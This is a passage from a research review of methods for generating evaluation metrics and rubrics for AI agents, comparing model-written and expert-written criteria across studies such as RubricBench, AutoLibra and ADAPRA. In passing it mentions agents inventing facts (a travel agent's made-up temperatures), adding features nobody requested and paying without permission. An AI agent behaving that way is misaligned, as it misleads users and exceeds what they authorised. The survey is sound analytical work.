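The same experiment could have tested EvalAgent's choice of metrics more fairly. Because the number of metrics was fixed, a judge could not have preferred EvalAgent for writing fewer, so a difference in relevance would have been better evidence that it chose well. But Zhou and colleagues report only Eval@1 for these evaluations.

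### Tests with newer models

Both models that wrote evaluations were released in 2025 by the same company. The results tentatively suggest that stronger models may need less guidance, at least when they write the code directly. Against the assistant with code and traces, EvalAgent's win-tie rate on relevance was 92.5% when Haiku 4.5 wrote the evaluations and 78.8% when the stronger Sonnet 4.5 did. But against the assistant that plans first, the rate rose slightly, from 83.8% with Haiku to 87.5% with Sonnet.

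Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer models as of December 2026. Two related experiments did use newer models and, unlike AgentEvalBench, both had known results against which researchers could check what the models had built.

In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 design judges for its own work as an agent. For each environment, the model received a general description, the policy document, the tools' names and inputs, and three sample tasks without answers, but no traces at this stage. It then wrote one to three judges, a rule for combining their scores and a pass threshold. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with the benchmarks' own records of success.

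| Environment | Tasks its own judges passed | Tasks actually completed |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 6% | 66.0% |
| AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps | 17% | 89.9% |
| Telecom customer service | 37% | 76.3% |
| Retail customer service | 64% | 83.3% |

The judges rarely approved a failed attempt, but they rejected many successful ones. A developer who took the 6% as the airline agent's success rate would think the agent nearly useless. The airline tasks come from the successor to τ-bench, and the airline answer key in the original τ-bench had known faults, but the gap is even wider in AppWorld.

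Asgari and colleagues wanted strict judges, because wrongly rejecting an attempt only leads to a second try, while wrongly approving one lets a failure through. The low pass rates therefore reflect this design choice as well as GPT-5.5's decisions, much as EvalAgent's short lists reflect its template. When the judges rejected an attempt, the agent tried again, and the second result replaced the first only if it scored clearly higher. This raised the success rate on the airline tasks from 62% to 66%. An evaluation can help improve an agent even when its estimate of the agent's performance is badly wrong.

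*EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave the models that built evaluations far more information than a vague request. Each builder received traces of seven models on an expensive benchmark, with the outcome of every run and each model's overall score. It had 16 hours to write about 50 cheaper tasks and the code to grade them. The new tasks were meant to rank ten models, including three whose results the builder had not seen, in the same order as the original benchmark.

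The researchers measured the share of pairs that the new benchmark put in the right order. Random ordering would give 0.5. Five models each built two benchmarks, one to imitate SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and one to imitate Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks). Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result, 0.69 on Terminal-Bench, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the worst, 0.41 on SWE-bench. The ten results averaged 0.53, barely better than chance.

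Checking a benchmark against known scores while building it didn't always help. On SWE-bench, GLM-5.2 tried seven ways of weighting its code tests, judge and structural checks, and its accuracy on the seven visible models rose from 0.65 to 0.75. But the benchmark it submitted scored only 0.55 on new answers the researchers collected from the same models.

This task is very different from choosing metrics for a hotel agent. Performance on short questions may not predict performance on long tasks, however well a builder understands the goal. But the result is a reason not to judge evaluations by their appearance. Zhu and colleagues' builders could produce complete sets of tasks and working graders that still ranked the models in nearly random order, and the problem was visible only by comparison with the reference scores.

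Some researchers who have plenty of traces still get their criteria from people. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) started with 20,000 records of real users working with coding agents and turned 129 of them into test tasks. They took the requests from the records, which they also used to reconstruct the users' files and software. To develop the criteria, they analysed people's written reasons for preferring one result to another. Experts then settled on 11 dimensions and gave accuracy 50% of the weight, code quality 35% and user experience 15%.

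## Criteria written by models compared with criteria written by people

AgentEvalBench does not record which metrics an evaluator should have chosen. In research on rubrics, experts have written criteria for the benchmark questions, so researchers can have a model write its own criteria for the same questions and compare the two sets. This is similar to choosing metrics for an agent, since the model has to work out from a short request what a good result would contain. However, most of this evidence concerns single answers rather than agent runs, so the effects may be larger or smaller for agents.

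### Judges with and without expert criteria

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers for *RubricBench*. People had already marked the better answer in each pair. The questions cover general conversation, programming, science, instruction following and safety. Experts wrote a rubric for each question, usually with four to six yes/no criteria. They didn't see the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to either one. They included requirements that a question only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

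Seven models then judged which answer in each pair was better. Each model judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the question, and with the expert rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the better answer. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Expert rubric | Gap between rubrics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
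| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

For six of the seven models, writing a rubric first added 1.6 to 6.5 points. Replacing that rubric with the experts' added another 22 to 28 points. The judge, the answers and the procedure stayed the same, so the difference must come from the criteria. It can't simply come from more detailed instructions, because the machine-written rubrics were often longer, with one method averaging 15 criteria per question.

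Stronger judges had only slightly smaller gaps, if any. GPT-5.1 gained more from the expert rubric than GPT-4o-mini did. The comparison doesn't include the much stronger models that have appeared since.

People also judge less accurately with machine-written criteria. Two annotators judged 100 of the pairs and chose the better answer 92% of the time with the expert rubric, but only 61% of the time with a rubric written by Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy fell from 83% to 54% on the same pairs. Evidently, even a careful reader can't make up for poor criteria while following them. The annotators never judged without a rubric, so it's unclear whether the machine-written one was worse than none.

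Extra computation let the models produce more criteria, but they still missed the important ones, and their scores didn't improve. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash stayed between 56.7% and 57.5% however many rubrics it sampled. When the models revised their rubrics, their scores changed by at most one point. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the expert rubric, and 85.3% with eight.

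Even with expert criteria, the judges chose the worse answer in about 15% of pairs or more. In one case, the rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that one answer lacked it, but still chose that answer for its better explanation.

### A savings question with no interest rate

One question in RubricBench, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", gives no interest rate. One answer asks the user for the rate and calculates nothing. The other assumes 3% and works out a figure.

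A single deposit of 120,000, with interest added once a year, grows to about 291,000 over 30 years at 3% and to about 519,000 at 5%. The result therefore depends mostly on the interest rate, which the user never supplied.

Under the expert rubric, the agent should point out that key information is missing, avoid calculating with guessed values, and ask the user for what it needs. Asking for the rate therefore scores better than guessing. The machine-written rubric checks whether the arithmetic is correct under the assumed values, so the answer based on guesses passes, while the request for the rate fails because it contains no result to check.

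Correct arithmetic is a good criterion for most questions about savings, but the model's rubric wrongly assumed that this one could be answered. The same mistake occurred with a request for Java code to translate every SQL database query into the format of another database, MongoDB. The experts wanted the answer to admit that covering every case is unrealistic, but the model's rubric called for specific software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned.

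The gap was widest on safety questions, where the right answer is often a refusal. Gemini 3 Flash chose the better answer in 25% of these pairs when it used its own rubrics and in 91% when it used expert rubrics. Its own rubrics tended to list what the user had asked for and reward the answer that delivered it.

An evaluator could make this mistake with the hotel agent. If a customer asks for a room without giving dates, a metric for correct prices would favour an agent that guesses the dates over one that asks for them. The evaluator also receives a request with missing details when a developer tells it only to "evaluate this agent". Following EvalKit's instruction to make "informed guesses", it fills in those details instead of asking for them, like the answer that assumes 3%.

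### Hard pairs and unmatched criteria

The gap of 22 to 28 points is probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs. They kept a pair if the question combined several requirements, if the final answer hid errors in the reasoning, or if the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident. A judge that goes by appearances will score below 50% on such pairs, as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 did without a rubric. When the better answer also looks better, a judge depends less on its criteria.

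But developers most need explicit criteria for difficult pairs, and agents do produce such answers. AWS's travel research agent, for example, invented temperatures.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria directly. They tested five published methods that have a model write rubrics.

| Method | Criteria per question | Expert criteria it found | Its criteria with no expert match |
|---|---|---|---|
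| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

The paper calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh. A criterion matched an expert's only if both would accept and reject essentially the same answers, so a somewhat broader version of an expert's criterion counted as unmatched. The experts also listed only essential conditions, so a sensible extra requirement would have no match in their list.

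Another result in the same paper supports a milder reading. A language model rated how necessary each criterion was to the user's request, and put 17.9% of the machine-written criteria and 10.1% of the experts' criteria in the lowest class, for invented or irrelevant ones. If the unmatched share was at least 54%, most unmatched criteria were probably at least loosely relevant. However, the rater may have been lenient towards criteria that a model would write.

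The low share of expert criteria found is harder to excuse. Even the best method missed nearly half of them, although it starts from general criteria that people chose. Unnecessary criteria also do harm, even when they are reasonable. If fifteen criteria have equal weight, an answer can fail the only essential one and still score 93%.

The accuracy results are the stronger evidence that models leave out conditions that determine which answer is better, because these results don't depend on how anyone defines a match.

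### Editing an answer to compare two rubrics

A developer needs a machine-written rubric to respond to the same changes in quality as an expert's, but the wording can differ. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) test this by having a model change an answer as little as possible so that it passes every criterion in one rubric. Then they check how far the score on the other rubric has moved. They also edit the original answer to fail every criterion.

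Suppose the second rubric has n criteria, and the answer meets m of them before the edit and m′ after it. The transfer is

Q⁺ = (m′ − m) / (n − m) for an edit that aims to pass, and

Q⁻ = (m − m′) / m for an edit that aims to fail.

Each formula divides the net change by the largest possible change. A value of 1 means the second rubric moved as far as it could, and 0 means there was no net change.

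In an invented example, an answer about a child's fever meets five of an expert's eight criteria. A model edits the answer to pass a machine-written rubric. The edited answer meets two more of the expert's criteria but fails one it had met, because the edit removed a useful warning. It now meets six, so Q⁺ = (6 − 5)/(8 − 5) = 33%. The model then edits the original answer to fail the machine-written rubric. This version meets only two of the expert's criteria, so Q⁻ = (5 − 2)/5 = 60%. For a set of questions, the researchers add up the numerators and denominators separately before dividing.

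The test used 105 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 wrote rubrics for the questions, and GPT-5.6 Terra wrote and edited the answers.

| Edit | Effect on the other rubric | Use of the machine-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the machine-written rubric | With Opus 5's rubrics, answers gained 11% of the expert criteria they had missed; with the other two models' rubrics, no significant gain | As a target for improving answers |
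| Pass the expert rubric | Only Qwen's rubrics registered a significant gain | To recognise better answers |
| Fail the machine-written rubric | Answers lost 55–70% of the expert criteria they had met | As a warning that quality has fallen |
| Fail the expert rubric | Answers lost 40–65% of the machine-written criteria they had met | To notice when quality falls |

The machine-written rubrics were therefore much better at detecting deterioration than at guiding improvement. On average, answers that met every criterion in Qwen's rubrics were no better by the physicians' standards than before.

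One likely reason is that models and physicians agree on the obvious requirements, which GPT-5.6 Terra, a strong model, had usually met already. Machine-written criteria that an answer passed scored about 4.5 for similarity to the closest expert criterion, on a scale from 0 to 9, while those it failed scored about 3.5. Models and physicians differ most over what a good answer still lacks, which is what a developer needs to know to improve an agent.

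The size of the edits explains part of the asymmetry. The model added or removed 78 words on average to make an answer pass a machine-written rubric, but changed 339 to make one fail, cutting the answer to 42% of its original length. An answer that loses more than half its text will fail many criteria in any rubric.

Skalnes and colleagues also edited answers for one criterion at a time, which kept their length much closer to the original. Fixing a single failed machine-written criterion did not change the result on the expert rubric in 82–87% of cases, while breaking a single passed one did not change it in 47–57%. The asymmetry therefore remained, although edits that broke a criterion still changed about twice as many words as edits that fixed one. It also appeared in answers from most of the other models they tried, but not in those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

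Standard comparisons did not reveal this pattern. All three models' rubrics scored between 0.3 and 0.75 on measures of overlap and of correlation between scores, where the maximum is 1. The overlap measure also depended heavily on what counted as a match. It fell from about 0.5 to about 0.1 when the researchers required one criterion to logically imply the other instead of only being similar to it.

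If the result holds for agents, machine-written metrics are better suited to regression evaluation than to finding improvements. EvalAgent's blank report is designed for finding improvements. A developer could make every recommended fix and raise the score, but an expert might notice little improvement.

### Expert examples and expert guidance

A model writes better rubrics when it can see rubrics that experts wrote for similar questions. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for 300 HealthBench questions. For each question, the system found the 20 most similar questions in a training set and added the physicians' rubrics for them to the prompt.

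| What the model received | Similarity to the physicians' rubric | Correlation with scores under it |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Rubrics for 20 random questions | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| Rubrics for the 20 most similar questions | 0.567 | 0.545 |

In both columns, 1 would mean perfect agreement. Random examples helped a little, probably because they showed the model the format and the usual level of detail. Similar examples helped more, reducing the share of expert criteria that the model missed from 56% to 41%, and the share of its own criteria with no expert match from 56% to 42%. Similar examples also worked better than training the model on physicians' rubrics, which gave a correlation of 0.457.

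However, the rubrics became more repetitive. One rubric awarded points if an answer urged the user to transfer to a better-equipped hospital and deducted points if it didn't, which counts the same advice twice.

Both kinds of rubric also contained a more basic error, which was to deduct points for doing the right thing. For a question from a woman in labour at a small rural health post, the model working from the question alone deducted five points from any answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications". With similar examples in the prompt, it deducted ten points for avoiding unsafe treatments. A judge that applied these criteria literally would penalise good answers. Such errors may help explain why answers averaged −0.035 under the rubrics written from the question alone, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics.

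Retrieval requires a collection of expert rubrics for related tasks. HealthBench provides one for health questions, but few developers have one for agents like theirs.

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to score full traces of financial research agents, including tool calls and results. Experts write general guidance once, including which evidence to accept and how to allocate points. Models then draft criteria for 200 recurring tasks, such as comparing company valuations, and experts screen the collection for faults and duplicates.

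For a new query, one agent separates the general task from the specific companies, dates and outputs, and looks for a matching task in the collection. GPT-5.6 Sol then researches the correct values with web search and code. Claude Opus 5 reopens the sources and recalculates the values. A program rejects any rubric that breaks the coded rules, for instance by relying on a source from after the cut-off date. None of the models is given the answers to be scored with the rubric.

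The researchers compared the resulting rubrics with expert rubrics on three financial benchmarks. An expert criterion counted as covered only if the generated rubric contained the same requirement with the same expected value. The comparison in the first two result columns is with a rubric that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a single call, which had the best coverage of the five alternatives. The last two columns show how closely each rubric's ranking of agents' answers matches the expert rubric's, where 1 means the same order.

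| Benchmark | Coverage, FinAutoRubric | Coverage, single call | Ranking, FinAutoRubric | Ranking, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 60.8% | 32.5% | 0.616 | 0.522 |
| FrontierFinance | 40.7% | 32.9% | 0.510 | 0.536 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 80.8% | 46.4% | 0.678 | 0.620 |

The differences in ranking between FinAutoRubric and the best alternative could be due to chance on all three benchmarks, though only narrowly on the first. Its gain in coverage is much clearer and comes from the expected values. When Lee and colleagues compared only the demands, without the values, the alternatives covered 47% to 95% of the expert criteria. Two of them, including the web-searching EvalAgent of Wadhwa and colleagues, then covered more than FinAutoRubric on every benchmark.

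So models can often name the topic that an expert would check, but they don't supply the fact that decides whether an answer passes. A criterion such as "Reports the correct debt ratio" leaves the judge to work out the ratio. Similarly, a metric for the hotel agent might require correct prices without listing them. An evaluator can sometimes find the missing facts through research, as FinAutoRubric does, without needing traces.

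The collection of reusable tasks contributed less than the reviews. On BigFinanceBench, coverage fell from 60.8% to 56.0% without the collection and to 41.9% without the reviews. The version without the collection still followed the experts' written principles, so this comparison understates what the experts added. The method is also slow. The model that writes the rubric may take up to an hour on one query, and the reviewers another 50 minutes.

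Lee and colleagues then questioned the expert rubrics they had used as the reference, because some contained confirmed errors. Three in-house analysts each compared the expert and generated rubrics for 45 queries without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated rubric in 107 of 135 judgements and the expert rubric in 21, with seven ties. The system had built its collection of tasks from in-house analysts' own queries, so analysts elsewhere might like its rubrics less. Still, a generated rubric that differs from an expert's may sometimes be better, so low agreement with a single expert rubric does not prove that the generated criteria are poor.

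### Criteria written after seeing the answer

An evaluator with traces can see what the agent produced before deciding what to measure, which the people who wrote these rubrics could not do. Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *CriticGen* that seeing the output first helps. They trained models to write a new rubric for each answer to a mathematical or reasoning problem, with criteria aimed at that answer's weaknesses.

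Two raters compared these rubrics with a fixed nine-item checklist, using 240 answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the tailored rubrics scored 3.97 for relevance and the checklist scored 3.33. For coverage of the important faults, the rubrics scored 4.24 and the checklist 4.03.

This is reasonable evidence that tailored criteria fit an answer better than generic ones. The raters never compared these rubrics with ones written from the question alone, so the result doesn't show that a model needs to see the answer. They also didn't compare the rubrics with criteria written by people. The training rubrics came from GPT-5, so the system learned to imitate criteria written by another model.

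Du and colleagues also report that their feedback improved 73% of answers, according to a GPT-5 judge that applied the same criterion used to guide the revisions. Skalnes and colleagues found that answers can improve on a machine-written rubric while barely improving on an expert's, so the 73% figure may overstate the benefit.

Another drawback of tailored criteria is that they change from one answer to the next. Du and colleagues measured how much the names of the criteria differed between two answers to the same question, on a scale from 0 (the same words) to 1 (no words in common). The average was 0.37, compared with 0.09 for two rubrics written from the question alone. The researchers consider this sensitivity a strength, and it probably is for feedback on a single answer. But a developer who wants to know whether a new version of an agent is better needs to apply the same criteria to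 both versions.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten people who had used services like theirs, and five language models wrote criteria for requests about nutrition or algebra. Each wrote a first list from the request, then revised it after reading three outputs.

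| Request | Expert | Lay user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on breakfast cereal | Less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, and at least 10% for fibre and for protein | Every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | A detailed assessment of added sugar and its possible effects |
| Explaining quadratic equations | Includes the standard form, ax² + bx + c | A few sentences of introduction first | States the quadratic formula correctly |

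The dietitian's and the model's criteria both covered added sugar, but only the dietitian's specified how much is too much. Lee and colleagues found the same difference in finance. The lay users cared more about layout, plain language and cost, which matter to a developer's customers even though an expert may overlook them.

After reading the outputs, all three groups shifted their criteria towards features the outputs already had. People are known to revise their criteria as they read, which is called criteria drift. The experts reacted to errors in the outputs and the lay users to gaps, while the models did neither. Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying on models alone at this stage could reinforce the errors in the outputs and produce criteria that fit flawed answers too closely. They see experts as particularly strong at writing criteria before anyone has read an output.

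The warning is based on interviews with 20 people and on very simple prompts to models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers didn't test whether the later criteria led to worse verdicts, and a current model may well notice errors that the older ones missed. But the warning is consistent with the results from software testing, where models wrote better tests from a description alone than from a description and faulty code.

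CriticGen's results don't contradict it either, because criteria can be highly relevant to an answer and still be limited by that answer. In the ten invented hotel searches, raters would find detailed criteria about price relevant to the agent's replies, although no customer had mentioned price. An evaluator could avoid this by writing its criteria from the requests before reading the traces. It could then check the traces for failures it hadn't anticipated from the requests, such as an invented price, without inferring the job from the agent's habits.

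## Metrics derived from runs plus feedback or known outcomes

Developers who can't describe a good run in general can often say what was wrong with a particular one. For some agents, existing records show how each run turned out, for example where it ranked in a competition or whether anyone kept the code it wrote. Several systems combine traces with such feedback or outcomes to work out which behaviours to measure.

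### From comments to metrics

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) starts with one free-form comment per run. A person reads the whole run and writes down what the agent did well or badly, which takes less than five minutes. They are instructed to describe specific behaviours and not to give general praise.

GPT-4o then splits each comment into separate points and finds the part of the trace that each point refers to. This produces a list of "aspects", each containing a behaviour, the remark about it and a plus or minus sign. Most comments give one or two aspects. For example, one user wrote that an agent had produced a consistent holiday plan but had frozen in the last couple of minutes. That comment gives one positive aspect and one negative one.

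Next, another model, o3-mini, groups similar behaviours from all the runs into metrics. For example, it groups freezing at the end of a run with writing a script quickly, because both concern how responsive the agent is. Each metric has a definition and lists of good and bad examples. Zhu and colleagues first tried ordinary statistical clustering, but it mostly grouped the behaviours by task.

Finally, a judge rates every run on every metric as +1, −1 or not applicable. An agent's score on a metric is the share of +1 ratings among the runs where the metric applies.

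The comments single out a few behaviours in a long trace and establish whether each one was good or bad.

### Coverage and redundancy

Zhu and colleagues check a set of metrics by comparing the judge's ratings with the comments. A rating matches an aspect if both concern the same behaviour in the same run and have the same sign.

Coverage = aspects with a matching rating ÷ all aspects

Redundancy = ratings with no matching aspect ÷ all ratings of +1 or −1

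Low coverage can mean that a metric is missing or that the judge disagrees with the person who wrote the comment.

Here is an invented example with four runs of the hotel agent and three metrics.

| Comment on the run | Meets the request | Quotes correct prices | Asks for missing details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the beach, as I asked, but for the wrong dates | −1 | +1 | n/a |
| Sensibly asked for my dates first | +1 | +1 | +1 |
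| Quoted the wrong price | +1 | −1 | n/a |
| No pool, and very slow | −1 | +1 | n/a |

The comments contain six aspects, and four of them match a rating: the wrong dates, the question about dates, the wrong price and the missing pool. Coverage is therefore 4/6, or 67%. The praise for the location has no match because the judge gave that run −1 for meeting the request, and the complaint about speed has no match because no metric covers speed. The judge gave nine ratings of +1 or −1, and five of them match no aspect of the comments, so redundancy is 5/9, or 56%.

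Suppose the evaluator now adds a speed metric, on which the judge gives the slow run −1 and the other three +1. The evaluator then considers a politeness metric, on which all four runs get +1.

| Set of metrics | Coverage | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The original three | 4/6 = 67% | 5/9 = 56% |
| With speed | 5/6 = 83% | 8/13 = 62% |
| With speed and politeness | 5/6 = 83% | 12/17 = 71% |

Zhu and colleagues use these two figures to choose the number of metrics. They generate 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics each, keep those whose coverage is within one percentage point of the highest, and select the one with the lowest redundancy. They then repeat the search with set sizes close to that of the selected set, and usually settle on a set within three rounds. In the hotel example, this rule would select the set of four metrics that includes speed.

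In the experiments, coverage levelled off at six to ten metrics, depending on the type of agent. That levelling-off point is a better basis for choosing the number of metrics than the fixed limit in EvalAgent's template, because it depends on how many different things people commented on.

A serious weakness of the rule is that it drops metrics for any behaviour nobody mentioned, even if a single lapse would be a disaster. For example, if the metric were "never pays for a booking without permission" and the agent asked permission in all four runs, nobody would have had a reason to mention it. The figures would be the same as for politeness, and the rule would drop the metric. A developer should therefore add metrics for rare but serious failures by hand.

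### How well AutoLibra's metrics hold up

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of agent. For CoGym, in which people work with an agent on tasks such as planning a trip, they used 197 runs with comments from the users. For Sotopia (simulated social conversations) and for WebArena and WebVoyager (tasks on websites), they used 100 runs each, and five of the researchers wrote the comments.

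The best set of metrics covered 88% of the aspects on WebArena and WebVoyager but only 60% on Sotopia, probably because its conversations are so varied. The metrics were built from comments on four-fifths of the runs, and coverage on the remaining fifth was less than five percentage points lower. This is good evidence that the metrics carry over to new runs, but not that they would suit different people. Except on CoGym, the same small group of experts on AI agents wrote the comments on both sets of runs.

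When Zhu and colleagues removed the examples attached to each metric and kept only the definitions, coverage fell by up to 30%, with the largest loss on CoGym. Without examples, a definition such as "communicates clearly" evidently leaves a judge too much room to decide what counts.

People also checked individual steps, using 40 cases per step for each type of agent. They marked 95% of the links between comments and behaviours as fully correct, 92% of the judge's ratings, and 90% of the matches between ratings and aspects. Nobody checked the grouping of behaviours into metrics, because that would have meant sorting more than 400 aspects by hand. Coverage provides an indirect check, but a vague metric can also score well by matching many different remarks. The unchecked grouping is the most important gap in the validation because it determines what the evaluator measures.

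A comparison with experts' categories gives some idea of the groups' quality. Earlier researchers had put 44% of WebVoyager failures under "navigation stuck". AutoLibra divided that category into four metrics, including error recovery and wasted steps, which are more useful for fixing the agent. But it missed faults in reading images, which the same researchers had blamed for 25% of failures, because both the annotators and the models saw the runs only as text. On Sotopia, five of the experts' seven dimensions had no counterpart among AutoLibra's metrics. Zhu and colleagues argue that other metrics already capture three of these, but accept that AutoLibra misses the rare behaviours covered by the other two, on relationships and social rules.

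The metrics also helped to improve an agent that plays Baba-Is-AI, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules. Two of the researchers revised the agent's prompt over three rounds to raise its scores on the metrics, without considering how many puzzles it solved. Its success rate across 40 tasks rose from 33.3% to 52.7%, although the metrics were derived from runs on only six of those tasks. The metrics therefore measured something that matters for success. But the experiment had no comparison group that revised the prompt directly from the comments, so the metrics may have added little beyond the comments themselves.

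Each round needed comments on only 18 runs, or less than 90 minutes of somebody's time.

### Comparing better and worse runs

An evaluator doesn't need comments if it knows which runs of the same task went better. *ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) took this information from Kaggle, which hosts data-science competitions and ranks the entries. An agent made five attempts at each of 38 competitions. *ADAPRA* compared each attempt only with the others at the same competition, so a low rank on a hard problem didn't make an attempt look bad.

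Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcript of each attempt and the files the agent left behind, then listed behaviours that might explain the result, 906 in total. The researchers kept the good behaviours from attempts in the top quarter and the faults from those in the bottom quarter, 519 in all, and had Claude group them into 17 criteria. These include whether the agent submitted the model that did best in its own tests and whether it changed its approach once repeated experiments stopped helping.

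The files were as important as the transcripts. About 70% of the good behaviours could be confirmed from the files alone, while about 60% of the faults showed only in the transcript. In one later task, a wrong file path made all 158,538 voice recordings load as silence. The agent's transcript contained no error message, but a supervising model found the fault by running code on the predictions, which were all "unknown".

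Eleven of the 17 criteria matched an item in a rubric that experts had written by hand, one matched partly, and five had no match. Naik and colleagues then added two criteria and had Sonnet 4.6 use all 19 to supervise the agent on 54 harder competitions, many with images, text or sound. Neither model could see the leaderboard. The agent's best attempt beat 31.8% of human entries on average, compared with 25.5% without supervision (p = 0.007). When the supervisor could also add task-specific criteria, the average rose to 36.1%.

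The criteria clearly carried over to harder tasks, but it is less clear how much the leaderboard contributed to them. Before reading each transcript, Sonnet 4.6 was told whether the attempt had ranked high or low, and it was instructed to look mainly for good behaviours in the top attempts and mainly for faults in the bottom ones. It found 238 good behaviours and 59 faults in the top group, and 53 good behaviours and 281 faults in the bottom group. These counts can't show which behaviours caused success, since the instructions alone would produce a similar pattern.

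Naik and colleagues also checked whether they had lost anything important by discarding 387 behaviours, most of which came from middling attempts or were at odds with the attempt's rank. A model could place 97.7% of these under one of the 17 criteria, compared with 98.3% of a sample of the behaviours they had kept. This too suggests that a model might have arrived at much the same list of criteria from unranked attempts, using its general knowledge of data science, though they didn't test such a list.

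In *MASRubric*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on problems with known solutions and kept the runs that ended in a wrong answer. A model then compared each of these runs with the solution and described the mistake, the situation in which it tends to occur and a check that would expose it. When another model applied these checks to the messages between agents, average accuracy on nine maths benchmarks rose from 51.2% to 52.7% in one system and from 50.9% to 53.7% in another. These gains are modest, and some of the benchmarks are so small that one question changes the score by 3.3 points.

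### Outcomes from real projects

Competitions and maths problems have clear results, but most agent work doesn't. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 38,241 conversations between programmers and a coding agent. They divided the conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request until the agent declared the job finished.

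They had two signs of success. One was whether the project accepted the proposed change containing the segment, which they knew for 6% of segments. The other was code survival, the share of the segment's lines that remained in the final accepted version, which they knew for 4%. If an agent wrote 200 lines and 150 remained, code survival is 75%.

The researchers had two models compare successful and unsuccessful conversations to find behaviours that might explain these outcomes. Experts merged, split and reworded the suggestions into 24 features. A model then labelled every segment without seeing its outcome. This is a fairer test than Naik and colleagues' procedure, because the model can't simply base its labels on the outcome.

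The next table gives the difference in success rate, in percentage points, between segments with and without each behaviour. SWE-bench and SWE-Gym are programming benchmarks that use tests to determine whether the agent succeeded.

| Behaviour | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the work incomplete | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Tests too little | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Misunderstands the user's goal | −25 | −16 | −5 |
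| Repeats a failed action three or more times | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Adds features nobody requested | −2 | −5 | +4 |
| User asks to undo earlier work | – | – | −13 |

In the last column, the first two figures could easily be due to chance, but the other four are statistically significant.

In real projects, incomplete work and poor testing made no measurable difference to outcomes, although an evaluator that relied on the benchmarks would treat them as two of the most serious faults. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noisy outcomes and to the difficulty of crediting one segment for a result that took several. That is plausible, since a user can ask for the missing part in the next message. Repeating a failed action was associated with better outcomes. This doesn't show that repetition helps, since it may be more common on long jobs that people were determined to finish.

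Code survival is also a flawed signal. Bad code survives if nobody notices it. Segments that produced no code to keep have no survival figure, so some of the worst failures are missing. The link between survival and requests to undo work is partly circular, because undoing the work removes the code.

Wang and colleagues then trained a small model, which they call a critic, to predict success from a trace. They measured its accuracy as the chance that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. A critic trained only on benchmark runs scored 0.45 at predicting code survival, no better than guessing. One trained on real outcomes scored 0.65, and one that also learned to predict the 24 features scored 0.69.

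That last improvement depends on how success is defined. It appeared when the researchers counted a segment as a success only if all its code survived. When only half the code had to survive, the critic with the features scored 0.54, and when it had to predict the exact share that survived, it scored 0.51. For predicting whether a project accepted a change, adding the features lowered the score from 0.64 to 0.58. The evidence that real outcomes are needed is much stronger than the evidence that these features help predict them.

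The features did help with a different task, choosing among several attempts at the same problem. Wang and colleagues had each critic choose one of eight attempts at each of 148 SWE-bench problems, all of which had both successful and failed attempts. The critic with the features chose a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the critic trained on outcomes alone and 57.9% for a random choice. The critic trained only on benchmark runs did so 45.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, even though this test also used a benchmark.

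### Sorting failed runs into categories

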